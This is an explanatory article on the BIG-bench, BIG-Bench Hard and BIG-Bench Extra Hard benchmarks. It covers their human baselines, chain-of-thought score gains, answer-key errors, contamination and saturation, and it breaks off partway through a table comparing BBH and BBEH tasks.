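# BIG-bench, BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard: how language models overtook a benchmark built to last

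## What BIG-bench measured and how its human baseline was set

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 language tasks that test what language models can and cannot do. A large group of researchers released it in June 2022. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. As models improved, researchers released two harder versions, BIG-Bench Hard later in 2022 and BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2025.

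Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark as a curated set of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. Every model answers the same questions, so anyone can compare two models, or this year's with last year's, by their scores. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models all score close to the maximum. On a 100-question test, a model with 97 right answers and a model with 98 differ by one answer, which may be luck. A high score on a saturated benchmark still shows that a model can do the tasks, but not which of several good models is better.

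The creators of BIG-bench collected tasks that they believed to be beyond the models of the day, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). They aimed to probe existing models and to extrapolate to future ones. The name alludes to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

### The tasks

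The project ran publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Contributors submitted tasks, and reviewers checked that each was new and that current models could not fully solve it. Reviewers also wanted a wide range of topics and languages. According to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022), the first release had 204 tasks, and the organisers planned to keep accepting and reviewing more. Later accounts put the number of authors at 450.

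One of the ten criteria for selecting tasks, quoted in *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, was that a task be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". This helps explain why some of the tasks are so odd. In one, the model reads a chess position written as text and must find the single winning move. In another, it must name the film that a string of emojis stands for. A third, novel_concepts, lists several things that seem unrelated, and the model must work out what they have in common. Its designers, quoted in *BenchBrowser* (2026), hoped that the things would seldom occur together in text, so that a model would gain little from word association. Other tasks cover linguistics, physics, software and social bias.

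BIG-bench's tasks reflect the interests of researchers, and Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) caution in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that such tasks may not match what people ask of language models. A high average score on BIG-bench therefore did not directly measure how useful a model was.

Each task is either a question file or a Python program. Most of the tasks that later researchers analysed are question files, which list inputs with their target answers. The scoring code compares the model's output with those answers. A program can prompt the model to continue a text, or can read the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. Unlike a question file, it can also run an exchange over several turns, building each new prompt from the model's last reply. The organisers also put together a small subset, BIG-bench Lite, for quicker testing. Ye and colleagues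 knew of no published account of how the organisers selected it.

Models were tested by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. For the emoji task, a prompt might contain three rows of emojis with their film titles and then a fourth row without one. The examples show what sort of answer the task calls for without changing the model itself, as training would. The records that Ye and colleagues gathered from the project cover prompts with zero, one, two, three and five examples. Performance typically jumps with the first example and then improves more steadily, by smaller amounts, with further ones.

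The organisers ran the tasks on several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and another Google family called BIG-G. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The BIG-G models ranged from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. Testing this range served the second aim, extrapolation, because if scores rise regularly with size, researchers can extend the curve to estimate the scores of larger models.

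In 2022, accuracy on BIG-bench rose slowly with model size. On multiple-choice tasks with three examples, BIG-G averaged nearly 33 percent with a few million parameters and about 42 percent with more than a hundred billion, a gain of roughly two percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend in a straight line would have suggested that BIG-bench would last for a very long time.

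Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of the 56,143 BIG-bench results in their cleaned dataset and had it predict the rest. Its predictions explained more than 95 percent of the variance in scores when the researchers held out results at random, and 86 percent when they held out whole model families on whole groups of tasks. In both tests, the network predicted scores for models of sizes similar to those it had trained on. Forecasting requires predicting the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, and the predictions were much less reliable when the researchers tested this by holding out the largest GPT-3 or the largest PaLM.

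### How the scores were combined

Each BIG-bench task has a preferred metric. Some tasks count exact matches with the target answer, and multiple-choice tasks count correct choices. Some tasks with longer answers use ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference text. Raw scores on these metrics are hard to combine, partly because ROUGE scores in the project's records run from 0 to 100 while the other two run from 0 to 1. The bigger problem is that guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. *PoETa v2* (2025), which describes a Portuguese benchmark with a similar scoring rule, gives the example that random guessing yields 25 percent on a four-option task and practically nothing on an open question. A plain average of the two would give random guessing a score of 12.5 percent.

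The remedy is to rescale every task before averaging. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give BIG-bench's formula:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{raw} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}}$$

The normalised score is 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low), where "raw" is the score on the task's own metric, "low" is a lower bound, which can be the score from random guessing, and "high" is an upper bound. A score of 0 is poor and 100 is very good. On BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, guessing gets 25 percent right and the best model got about 76 percent. With guessing as the low and a perfect score as the high, the model's normalised score is 100 × (76 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 68. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

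DeepMind used a simpler correction, subtracting chance without the division, when it tested its model Gopher on 62 of the multiple-choice tasks before BIG-bench's official release. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the correction left the broad pattern of results unchanged, although the corrected scores tracked model size more closely. With subtraction alone, a perfect score is 50 on a two-option task and 75 on a four-option task. The division in BIG-bench's formula raises both to 100.

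The upper bound is harder to justify than the lower one because, as Longjohn and colleagues point out, a baseline such as guessing provides a natural lower bound, but there is no equally obvious choice for the upper. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, human experts would be expected to score close to 100 on BIG-bench's scale. The best models of 2022 averaged below 20 across all tasks.

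### The human raters

The organisers had people do the same tasks so that the models' scores could be compared with human ones. These raters could search the internet, while the models had only their training and the prompt. The average-rater baseline is the mean score of the people who attempted a task, and the best-rater baseline is the highest score among them.

No model beat the best rater on any task, but the best model beat the average rater on some, including the Hindu mythology questions. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports approximate raw scores for those questions, and the normalised scores are calculated from them using the formula above.

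| Hindu mythology questions | Raw score (%) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 0 |
| Average rater | 61 | 48 |
| Best model | 76 | 68 |
| Best rater | 100 | 100 |

The same model therefore scores well above one human baseline and far below the other. How much either comparison means depends on who the raters were, and published accounts give little detail about them. Kearns describes them as a team of relevant human experts, Synced as human evaluators, and *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* simply as a team of humans. Neither Synced nor *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* gives the number of raters, their qualifications, their pay or the time they spent on a task.

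The scores cast some doubt on whether the raters were "experts". A scholar of Hindu mythology with a search engine ought to get far more than 61 percent on a multiple-choice test of the subject. One rater got every question right, so the questions were evidently answerable. The likelier explanation is that many raters did not know the subject or did not spend long looking things up. We can't tell which from the mean, and it may not even reflect a typical rater's score. A group in which 48 percent knew every answer and 52 percent guessed blindly would also average 61 percent.

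The best-rater baseline is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of people who attempt a task, and readers cannot judge how demanding it is without knowing that number. The best rater may also differ between tasks, such as chess and mythology, so a model that matched every best-rater score might be matching a composite of several people rather than any one person. For a single task, though, the best-rater score is closer to an expert standard than the average-rater score is.

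Like BIG-bench, earlier language benchmarks relied on hired workers, although some documented them more fully. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) describes the whole procedure. Workers on an online platform practised on 20 examples of each task, and those who got fewer than 65 percent right could not go on. The researchers deliberately set this threshold low because they wanted only a reasonable effort and could not fully prevent workers from changing their practice answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each test item.

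*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and judged them unreliable. In one case, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The paper also describes baselines that combine workers' answers by majority vote. A vote of five people tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so it usually beats the average member of the group. Such a baseline therefore measures something different from BIG-bench's average rater score, even if the same people did both benchmarks.

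More recent work sets a much higher standard for reporting human baselines. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how it was measured, including whether the participants were average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also warns that small samples give noisy baselines.

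The right comparison group depends on the claim being made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the model. Beating that group's average would mean beating the average educated adult, which is a clear but modest claim. BIG-bench's comparison would not meet the equal-tools requirement, but its raters had the advantage in tools, which makes any wins by the models somewhat more impressive.

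*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, shows how much work it takes to set a baseline that can support a claim about experts. Its makers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, many from leading laboratories, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, under the same limits on time and computing power, and the better attempt became the baseline.

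BIG-bench's average rater fits neither design. Readers cannot treat the mean score as the general public's level without knowing how the organisers chose the raters, and a mean that includes people who did not know the subject is lower than the mean for those who did. This is easy to overlook because, as Kearns notes, researchers call a model's performance "superhuman" when it passes average human accuracy.

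The average rater nonetheless became the standard for deciding which tasks were still hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BIG-Bench Hard excluded tasks that had no human baseline, which shows that the raters had not covered every task, and tasks on which the best reported model had already beaten the average rater. The second rule excluded the mythology questions, although the best model still scored 24 points below the best rater.

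## How models passed the average human rater

Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, two months before BIG-bench's official release. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reported that PaLM, with five examples in the prompt, did better on average on BIG-bench tasks than the people who had attempted the same tasks. PaLM's scores were also still rising steadily with model size.

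BIG-bench had more than 150 tasks at the time. The comparison covered 58 of them, on which Google could also test PaLM against two earlier models, Gopher and Chinchilla. PaLM's average score over those tasks was higher than the average rater's, but a model can achieve that while scoring lower on most of them. Suppose the average rater scores 60 on each of five tasks. A model that scores 100, 90, 50, 45 and 40 averages 65, even though the average rater does better on three of the five. Researchers had to look at the tasks one by one to find out what models still could not do.

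### Choosing the hard tasks

That search produced BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), published in October 2022, four months after BIG-bench. Its makers removed tasks from the full collection using five criteria, which *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* lists.

Four of the criteria are practical. BIG-Bench Hard excludes tasks with more than three subtasks, tasks with fewer than 103 examples (probably to allow three for the prompt and 100 for testing), and tasks without a human baseline. It includes only multiple-choice and exact-match tasks, which a program can mark without judging the wording.

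The fifth criterion excluded any task on which a reported model had already beaten the average rater. A task could therefore be missing from BBH because a model had done well on it or because it was awkward to score. So BBH is not a complete list of BIG-bench's hardest tasks, and it includes none that call for long written answers.

This left 23 tasks with 6,511 questions in total, according to LLM Stats' leaderboard page *BIG-Bench Hard*. Some papers count 27 tasks because two of the 23 have three subtasks each, as *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) explains. Most of the 27 have 250 questions. About half of the tasks are algorithmic, such as sorting words, evaluating a logical expression or tracking objects as they change hands. The others test language and general knowledge. In one, the model picks the film most similar to four others. In another, it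 decides which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The models that had failed these tasks had answered directly. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The BBH paper did this with few-shot prompts, giving three worked examples for each task that showed the reasoning as well as the answer.

In one BBH task, models evaluate logical expressions such as "not ( ( not not True ) )". A model that answers directly must output "True" or "False" immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, it can work from the inside out. "Not True" is False, so "not not True" is True, and the whole expression reduces to "not True", which is False.

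Both routes can lead to the right answer, but the second breaks one hard prediction into several easy ones. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it does more computation when it writes more words. It can also use each intermediate result when it predicts what comes next.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by a large margin without further training. With it, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, did so on 17, a result reported in the paper that introduced BBH.

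*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller breakdown for another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, using three examples per prompt. It also reports the human scores.

| BBH tasks | Average rater (%) | Best rater (%) | Direct answers (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 64 | 92 | 41 | 71 |
| Language and knowledge | 71 | 97 | 67 | 74 |
| All 23 | 68 | 95 | 55 | 72 |

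Most of the gain came from the algorithmic tasks. On a task about working out who is telling the truth, the model went from 54 percent, barely better than guessing, to 100 percent. Writing out steps made it slightly worse on some language tasks. For example, its score on film recommendations fell from 85 to 81 percent. The model beat the average rater on 6 of the 23 tasks with direct answers and on 15 with chain-of-thought prompting. It passed the raters' overall average while still losing to them on eight tasks.

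The overall gain was 17 percentage points. If scores rose with model size as BIG-G's had on BIG-bench, a gain that large would take more than eight tenfold increases in size. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that a forecast based on size alone could have been badly wrong. Size still mattered, because chain-of-thought prompting helped only the largest of the four OpenAI models tested.

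### Worked examples with bad logic

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) tested whether these gains occur because the worked examples teach a model to reason correctly about the task. It gave Codex examples in which the reasoning was wrong.

They ran every BBH task with three kinds of prompt. One asked for the answer alone, another contained three worked examples with valid reasoning, and the last contained the same three examples with nonsensical steps but correct final answers. For the logical expression above, the nonsensical reasoning is that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" must mean "not True". A second instance of the same mistake cancels out the first and leads to the correct answer, False. The researchers wrote each invalid example once and did not adjust it to improve the scores.

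Valid examples gave the highest average accuracy across the tasks, with invalid examples close behind, and both beat direct answers. No kind of prompt was best on every task. The paper plots the averages but doesn't give exact figures.

While preparing the prompts, the researchers found errors in the original worked examples for at least three BBH tasks. One arithmetic example changes −41 to −61 partway through, then multiplies it by −3 and gets 123, the right answer for −41. BBH's creators confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. Some of the gains first reported on BBH therefore came from prompts with faulty reasoning.

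The experiment makes it unlikely that valid logic in the examples is the main source of the improvement. The examples may help mostly by getting the model to write out steps at all, and by showing how to lay them out. But the invalid examples were still partly correct. The one about logical expressions gives the correct order of operations and works through the expression in stages. The researchers also marked only the final answers, so Codex may have reasoned validly even after reading invalid examples. They tested only one model, and others may be more sensitive to bad examples.

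### The scores in developers' reports

Once chain-of-thought prompting became standard, developers regularly included BBH in their reports on new models. Google's *Gemini* (2023) compares several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which Google ran itself in November 2023. Later scores come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) and *Model Card Addendum* (October 2024). All scores in the table come from prompts with three worked examples.

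| Reported | Months after BBH | Model | BBH score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 14 | Llama 2 | 51.2 | Google |
| December 2023 | 14 | GPT-3.5 | 66.6 | Google |
| December 2023 | 14 | PaLM 2-L | 77.7 | Google |
| December 2023 | 14 | GPT-4 | 83.1 | Google |
| December 2023 | 14 | Gemini Ultra | 83.6 | Google |
| March 2024 | 17 | Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | 19 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | Google, quoted by Anthropic |
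| June 2024 | 20 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1 | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 93.2 | Anthropic |

The average human rater scored 68 percent on BBH. Codex beat the average rater on most individual tasks in October 2022, the month BBH came out. In the table, a model's overall average first passes 68 percent in a report from December 2023, 14 months later. That gap is an upper limit because the models in the report were not new, and text-davinci-003, which also passes 68 percent, is older than GPT-4.

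No model in the table reached the best-rater average of 95 percent. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, about two points short after 24 months. The best rater got every question right on 18 of the 23 tasks, but scored only 25 percent on multi-step arithmetic, where the average rater scored 10. A typical question is (−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7), which can be solved with a calculator and some patience. A perfect score on this task would have raised the best-rater average to about 98 percent.

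A model did pass the best raters on the algorithmic tasks. Li and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write a program for each question. A computer ran the lines it could, and the model predicted the results of the others, such as a line that checks whether a sentence is sarcastic. This raised the model's score on the algorithmic tasks from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 92 percent for the best raters, who could not run code. The model's average on the language tasks stayed at 74 percent.

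With the same method, GPT-4 scored 91 percent across all 23 tasks in tests that Li and colleagues ran between October 2023 and January 2024. A model with access to a code interpreter could therefore score above 90 percent at least five months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released.

GPT-4's score also varied widely with the set-up. *SELF-DISCOVER* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) tested it without worked examples. It scored 58 percent when answering directly, 75 percent when asked to reason first, and 81 percent with the paper's own method, in which the model picks suitable reasoning strategies from a list and turns them into a plan for each task. With three worked examples and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Google measured 83.1 percent and Li and colleagues measured 88. Some of this spread may come from different versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI updated several times.

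Marking can also affect scores. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) points out that a widely used scoring program looks for one exact closing sentence, and some models gave the right answer in other words. Differences of a few points between laboratories are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. They can even change whether a model appears to have passed the average rater. GPT-3.5 scored 66.6 percent in Google's test, below the average rater, and 73 percent in Li and colleagues' test, above it.

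Comparisons within one laboratory are safer. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months apart, and the newer one was clearly more capable. It scored 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source software, while the older one scored 33.4 percent. Their BBH scores differed by only 0.1 points and so no longer reflected the improvement.

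### What BBH is still good for

The top of the BBH leaderboard has barely changed since. In May 2026, LLM Stats still ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. More than half of the 21 models it listed had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

BBH remains useful for models of that size. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) used it to compare Google models with between 270 million and 9 billion parameters in each of their main components. They tested each model before and after instruction training, which teaches a model that only continues text to follow requests. Scores ranged from 22.9 to 74.4 percent before this training and from 10 to 80.4 percent after it. The smallest model scored 10 percent, well below the 26 percent expected from random guessing, probably because it failed to give its answers in the required form. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 50.9 to 71.7 percent,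 which puts it above the average rater with less than a hundredth of PaLM's parameters.

BBH also suits models that have not yet had instruction training, because a model that can only continue text can still follow the pattern of three worked examples. Anthropic's June 2024 comparison includes an early version of Meta's Llama 3 400B, using the model without instruction training for BBH and one other test and the instruction-trained model for the rest. Harder benchmarks can be worse for this kind of work. Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested on BIG-Bench Extra Hard scored below 11 percent, which leaves much less room to tell them apart.

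## What a high BIG-Bench Hard score does and does not show

A BBH score is the percentage of a model's answers that match the answer key. A model can match the key by guessing, by spotting a pattern in the questions or by recalling an answer from its training data. It can also lose points for a correct answer if the key is wrong. These possibilities affect scores by very different amounts.

### Guessing, shortcuts and short questions

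BBH has 8 tasks with only two possible answers and another 5 with at most five, according to the paper "BIG-Bench Extra Hard". Developers report BBH scores as plain percentages, without the correction for chance that BIG-bench applied. A model that knows 80 percent of the answers on a two-option task and guesses the rest will therefore score about 90 percent.

Luck affects scores more on tasks with few questions. Kearns lists 178 questions for snarks, a two-option task about detecting sarcasm. A model that guessed at random would usually score between 43 and 57 percent, so a score of 55 percent would not show skill.

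Random guessing scores about 26 percent on BBH overall. Rescaling with BIG-bench's formula would turn a score of 93 into about 91, and the average rater's 68 into about 57. Guessing noticeably inflates middling scores but accounts for little of a score above 90.

A shortcut is a surface pattern that reveals the answer. In the geometric shapes task, the model reads drawing commands written in SVG, a format that describes images as text, and names the shape they draw. The command "L" draws a straight line to a new point. The BIG-Bench Extra Hard team noticed that three "L" commands always meant a triangle in this task, so a model could recognise triangles by counting letters. This rule fails outside BBH, because three "L" commands followed by "Z", which closes the outline with one more line, can draw a square.

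The research group Epoch AI describes BBH's problems as "crafted to avoid shortcuts", but at least one task, geometric shapes, is an exception. The shortcut's presence doesn't prove that models used it. BBH marks only the final answer, which is the same whether a model traces the coordinates or counts letters. Researchers could tell the two methods apart by testing models on new drawings where counting letters gives the wrong answer.

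BBH questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters (roughly 120 words), and most need only a few steps. If a model got each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would solve 95 percent of five-step problems but only 61 percent of fifty-step ones. A model can therefore score high on BBH and still often fail on longer problems, which is one reason BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses longer inputs.

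Epoch AI notes that gains on BBH often come with better handling of long texts. This may be because newer models tend to improve at many things at once. BBH's questions are too short to directly test how well a model handles long texts.

### Errors in the answer key

If 3 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97 percent. Ambiguous questions also lower the score such a model can expect, because it can give a defensible answer that differs from the one in the key.

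In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in fifteen benchmarks, including three BBH tasks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100 percent should be possible.

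| BBH task | Questions checked | Flawed questions | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (three objects) | 200 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Object counting | 200 | 9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Navigate | 200 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

In object counting, the model adds up the items in a list. A perfect model that disagreed with the answer key on all nine flawed questions would score 95.5 percent. But removing those questions cut the average number of errors by only 1.5, so a typical model had matched the key on seven or eight of the nine. The highest score in practice is probably closer to 99 percent. More than nine questions may be flawed, because the researchers did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

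About three-quarters of the errors on object counting were the models' own, as were all the errors on the other two tasks. One list contained a stove, two tables, three toasters, three chairs and six other single items, for a total of 15. OpenAI's o1-preview listed the quantities correctly but gave the total as 14.

Another question, from the logical deduction task, concerns a motorcycle, a minivan and a tractor. The minivan is older than the tractor and is the second-newest of the three, so the tractor is the newest. Vendrow and colleagues list seven models that chose the motorcycle. One was o3-mini, a reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering.

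None of the errors the team examined on navigate, a task in which the model follows walking directions, came from a faulty answer key. Yet researchers tend to blame the key for the remaining errors once scores on an old benchmark reach 90 or 95 percent, and they move on to a harder test.

However, the three tasks are not representative of BBH. A program generated their questions and worked out the answers, which leaves little room for mistakes in the answer key. Other BBH tasks, such as recommending a film or spotting sarcasm, depend on human judgement, and Vendrow and colleagues did not check any of those. Elsewhere in the study, they found problems with 2.5 percent of the questions in a test of pronouns and 36 percent in a test of reading comprehension. The error rate for BBH's human-written tasks could plausibly lie anywhere in that range.

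A task in the full BIG-bench collection, though not in BBH, gives an example of how such an error can arise. It asks for translations into Gornam, an invented language. *DCA-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI systems can find faults in datasets, includes a user's report that one of the translations seems to lack a plural ending that the other examples use.

The missing audit matters most for the best scores. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one error between them on the cleaned versions of the three tasks, which have 591 questions in total. Both scored about 93 percent on all of BBH. Although the prompts differed, most of the seven points they lost must come from other tasks. Without an audit of those tasks, we can't tell how many of the seven points a better model could gain.

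### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. BIG-bench's files are public, so they can easily end up in the web text that developers collect. The organisers anticipated this and put a canary string, a unique series of letters and digits, in the files. Developers could search their data for the string and remove any document that contained it. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, people were also meant to include the string when they discussed the benchmark.

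Some BIG-bench material still ended up in training data. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally been mixed into the model's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. The forum post lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model is extremely unlikely to produce the exact string by chance, so the string must have appeared in their training data.

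But the string can appear without any test questions. Blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes include it, and many later benchmarks built it into their own markers. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google removes text containing benchmark questions, with or without the string, and does not filter by the string itself. If this works well, Gemini 3 Pro could have learned the string without seeing the questions. The post's author thinks this method is weaker than filtering by the string, because it can miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, while the commenter thinks it is stronger.

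OpenAI's disclosure is better evidence of exposure than a reproduced string because it concerns the benchmark's contents. It still doesn't show how much the exposure raised GPT-4's scores, if at all. Researchers could measure that by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. This would take little work for tasks whose questions are generated by a program.

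GPT-4's results are weaker evidence about memorisation. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 scored far lower when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. A model that had memorised the answers should do well even when it answers directly, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's higher scores. Contamination could still have helped in subtler ways, such as by making the model familiar with how a task works.

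### Whether BBH is saturated

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* describes BBH as saturated because the best models score above 90 percent. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, lists BBH among those that remain unsaturated despite years of use.

They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models score too alike to be told apart and the best score is close to the ceiling. To measure this, they take the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard and calculate an index between 0 and 1:

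$$\text{index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. SE is the standard error, an estimate of how much the gap between the scores might vary by chance. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1.

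The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, so that the size of a test does not dominate the result. BBH's 6,511 questions therefore count as only about 81. The examples below use invented scores.

| First score (%) | Fifth score (%) | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
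| 93 | 87 | 4.7 | 1.28 | 0.20 | Low |
| 93 | 91 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.80 | High |
| 43 | 41 | 7.8 | 0.26 | 0.94 | Very high |

The last row has the highest index even though the models get more than half the questions wrong, because the index measures how close the scores are to one another and doesn't directly account for their distance from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call a benchmark "stagnated" when its top models have similar scores that are well below the ceiling.

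The square root also has a large effect. With the usual formula, the two-point gap in the second row would be more than four standard errors, and the index would be practically zero. By that standard, BBH could still separate models that score 93 and 91 percent.

Akhtar and colleagues do not publish BBH's index or the five scores behind it. The developers' scores in the previous section suggest how the index could be low. The top five range from 93.2 percent for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83.6 percent for Gemini Ultra, which gives an index of about 0.02. But Google reported Gemini Ultra's score ten months before Anthropic reported the upgraded Claude's, so much of the gap reflects progress over that time. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether BBH can separate the best models available at any one time.

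Such a gap can remain on an out-of-date leaderboard for years. LLM Stats still ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in May 2026, which suggests the developers of newer leading models had not published BBH scores. If they had, the top five would probably all be above 90 percent and the index would be much higher.

For leading models, the BIG-Bench Extra Hard team has the better case, but scores above 90 percent alone don't prove it, because a benchmark on which models scored 91, 94 and 98 percent could still rank them. The stronger evidence is that the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on BBH but very differently on software problems.

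Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones. If leaked answers were the main reason top scores converge, the private benchmarks should have been less saturated, although the study included only eight of them.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula works. A larger n reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant.

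### Predicting other scores from BBH

A model's BBH score is also an imperfect guide to its performance on the rest of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues tested this with their neural network for predicting BIG-bench results. They gave it a model family's scores on a small set of tasks, had it predict the family's scores on the others, and compared different sets of tasks to find which gave the best predictions.

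"How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities? A Case Study on BIG-bench" tested how well a model's scores on a small set of tasks predict its performance across BIG-bench. The best of 5,000 candidate sets of 8 tasks worked as well as BBH, which has 24 tasks in the paper's data. Even 16 tasks picked at random did about as well. BBH's creators chose tasks that models found hard, so they were not trying to represent all of BIG-bench.

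Relying on BBH could even reverse which of two models looks better. Given BBH scores, the network predicted that a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters would beat a version of GPT-3 on 20 percent of tasks, lose on 10 percent and tie on the rest. The BIG-G model actually won on 14 percent and lost on 30 percent.

The network's accuracy can make future models seem easier to forecast than they are. Many of the scores it predicted well fell between known results. For example, a model's score with two examples in the prompt is easy to estimate from its scores with one and three. Even in the harder test, which held out whole model families on whole groups of tasks, the training data included those families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the same tasks.

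A future model has no such neighbours larger than itself. When Ye and colleagues held out the largest GPT-3, the variance explained fell to 70 percent. For the largest PaLM it fell to 15 percent, with a typical error of about 27 points on a 100-point scale. That PaLM was the first model whose average passed the average rater's, so the method did worst on the result that most needed forecasting. Ye and colleagues left chain-of-thought prompting to future work, so their network could not predict the large gains that this technique brought on BBH.

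## How BIG-Bench Extra Hard was built and how fast its scores rose

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) in a paper of the same name in February 2025, 28 months after BBH. They replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. They wanted to leave the best models room to improve, and to remove weaknesses such as short questions and answers that were easy to guess.

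### Building the tasks

The team tested every draft task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model. Both were fast Google models that were strong for their time. The team kept replacing tasks or adding other kinds of difficulty until both models scored below 70 percent on every task.

The BBH task Boolean Expressions, in which models evaluate logical expressions, shows how this worked. The team first made the expressions much longer, but accuracy stayed high. They read the model's answers and found that it was turning each expression into a line of Python code, which can evaluate expressions of any length. So they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences of the same truth value, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" for "True". Python cannot evaluate such sentences, so the model has to judge each fact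 itself before combining them.

Other tasks became harder in different ways.

| Skill | BBH task | BBEH task |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Count items in a short list | Count one type of object in a very long list with many distractors |
| Adjective order | Recognise the usual English order | Work out the order in an invented variant of English from examples |
| Shapes | Name the one shape that a set of commands draws | Name several shapes and ignore commands that belong to none of them |
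| Sorting | Sort words alphabetically | Sort by a changed alphabet, or find the mistake in someone's sorting |
| Time | Follow one sequence of events | Find a meeting time that fits several calendars |
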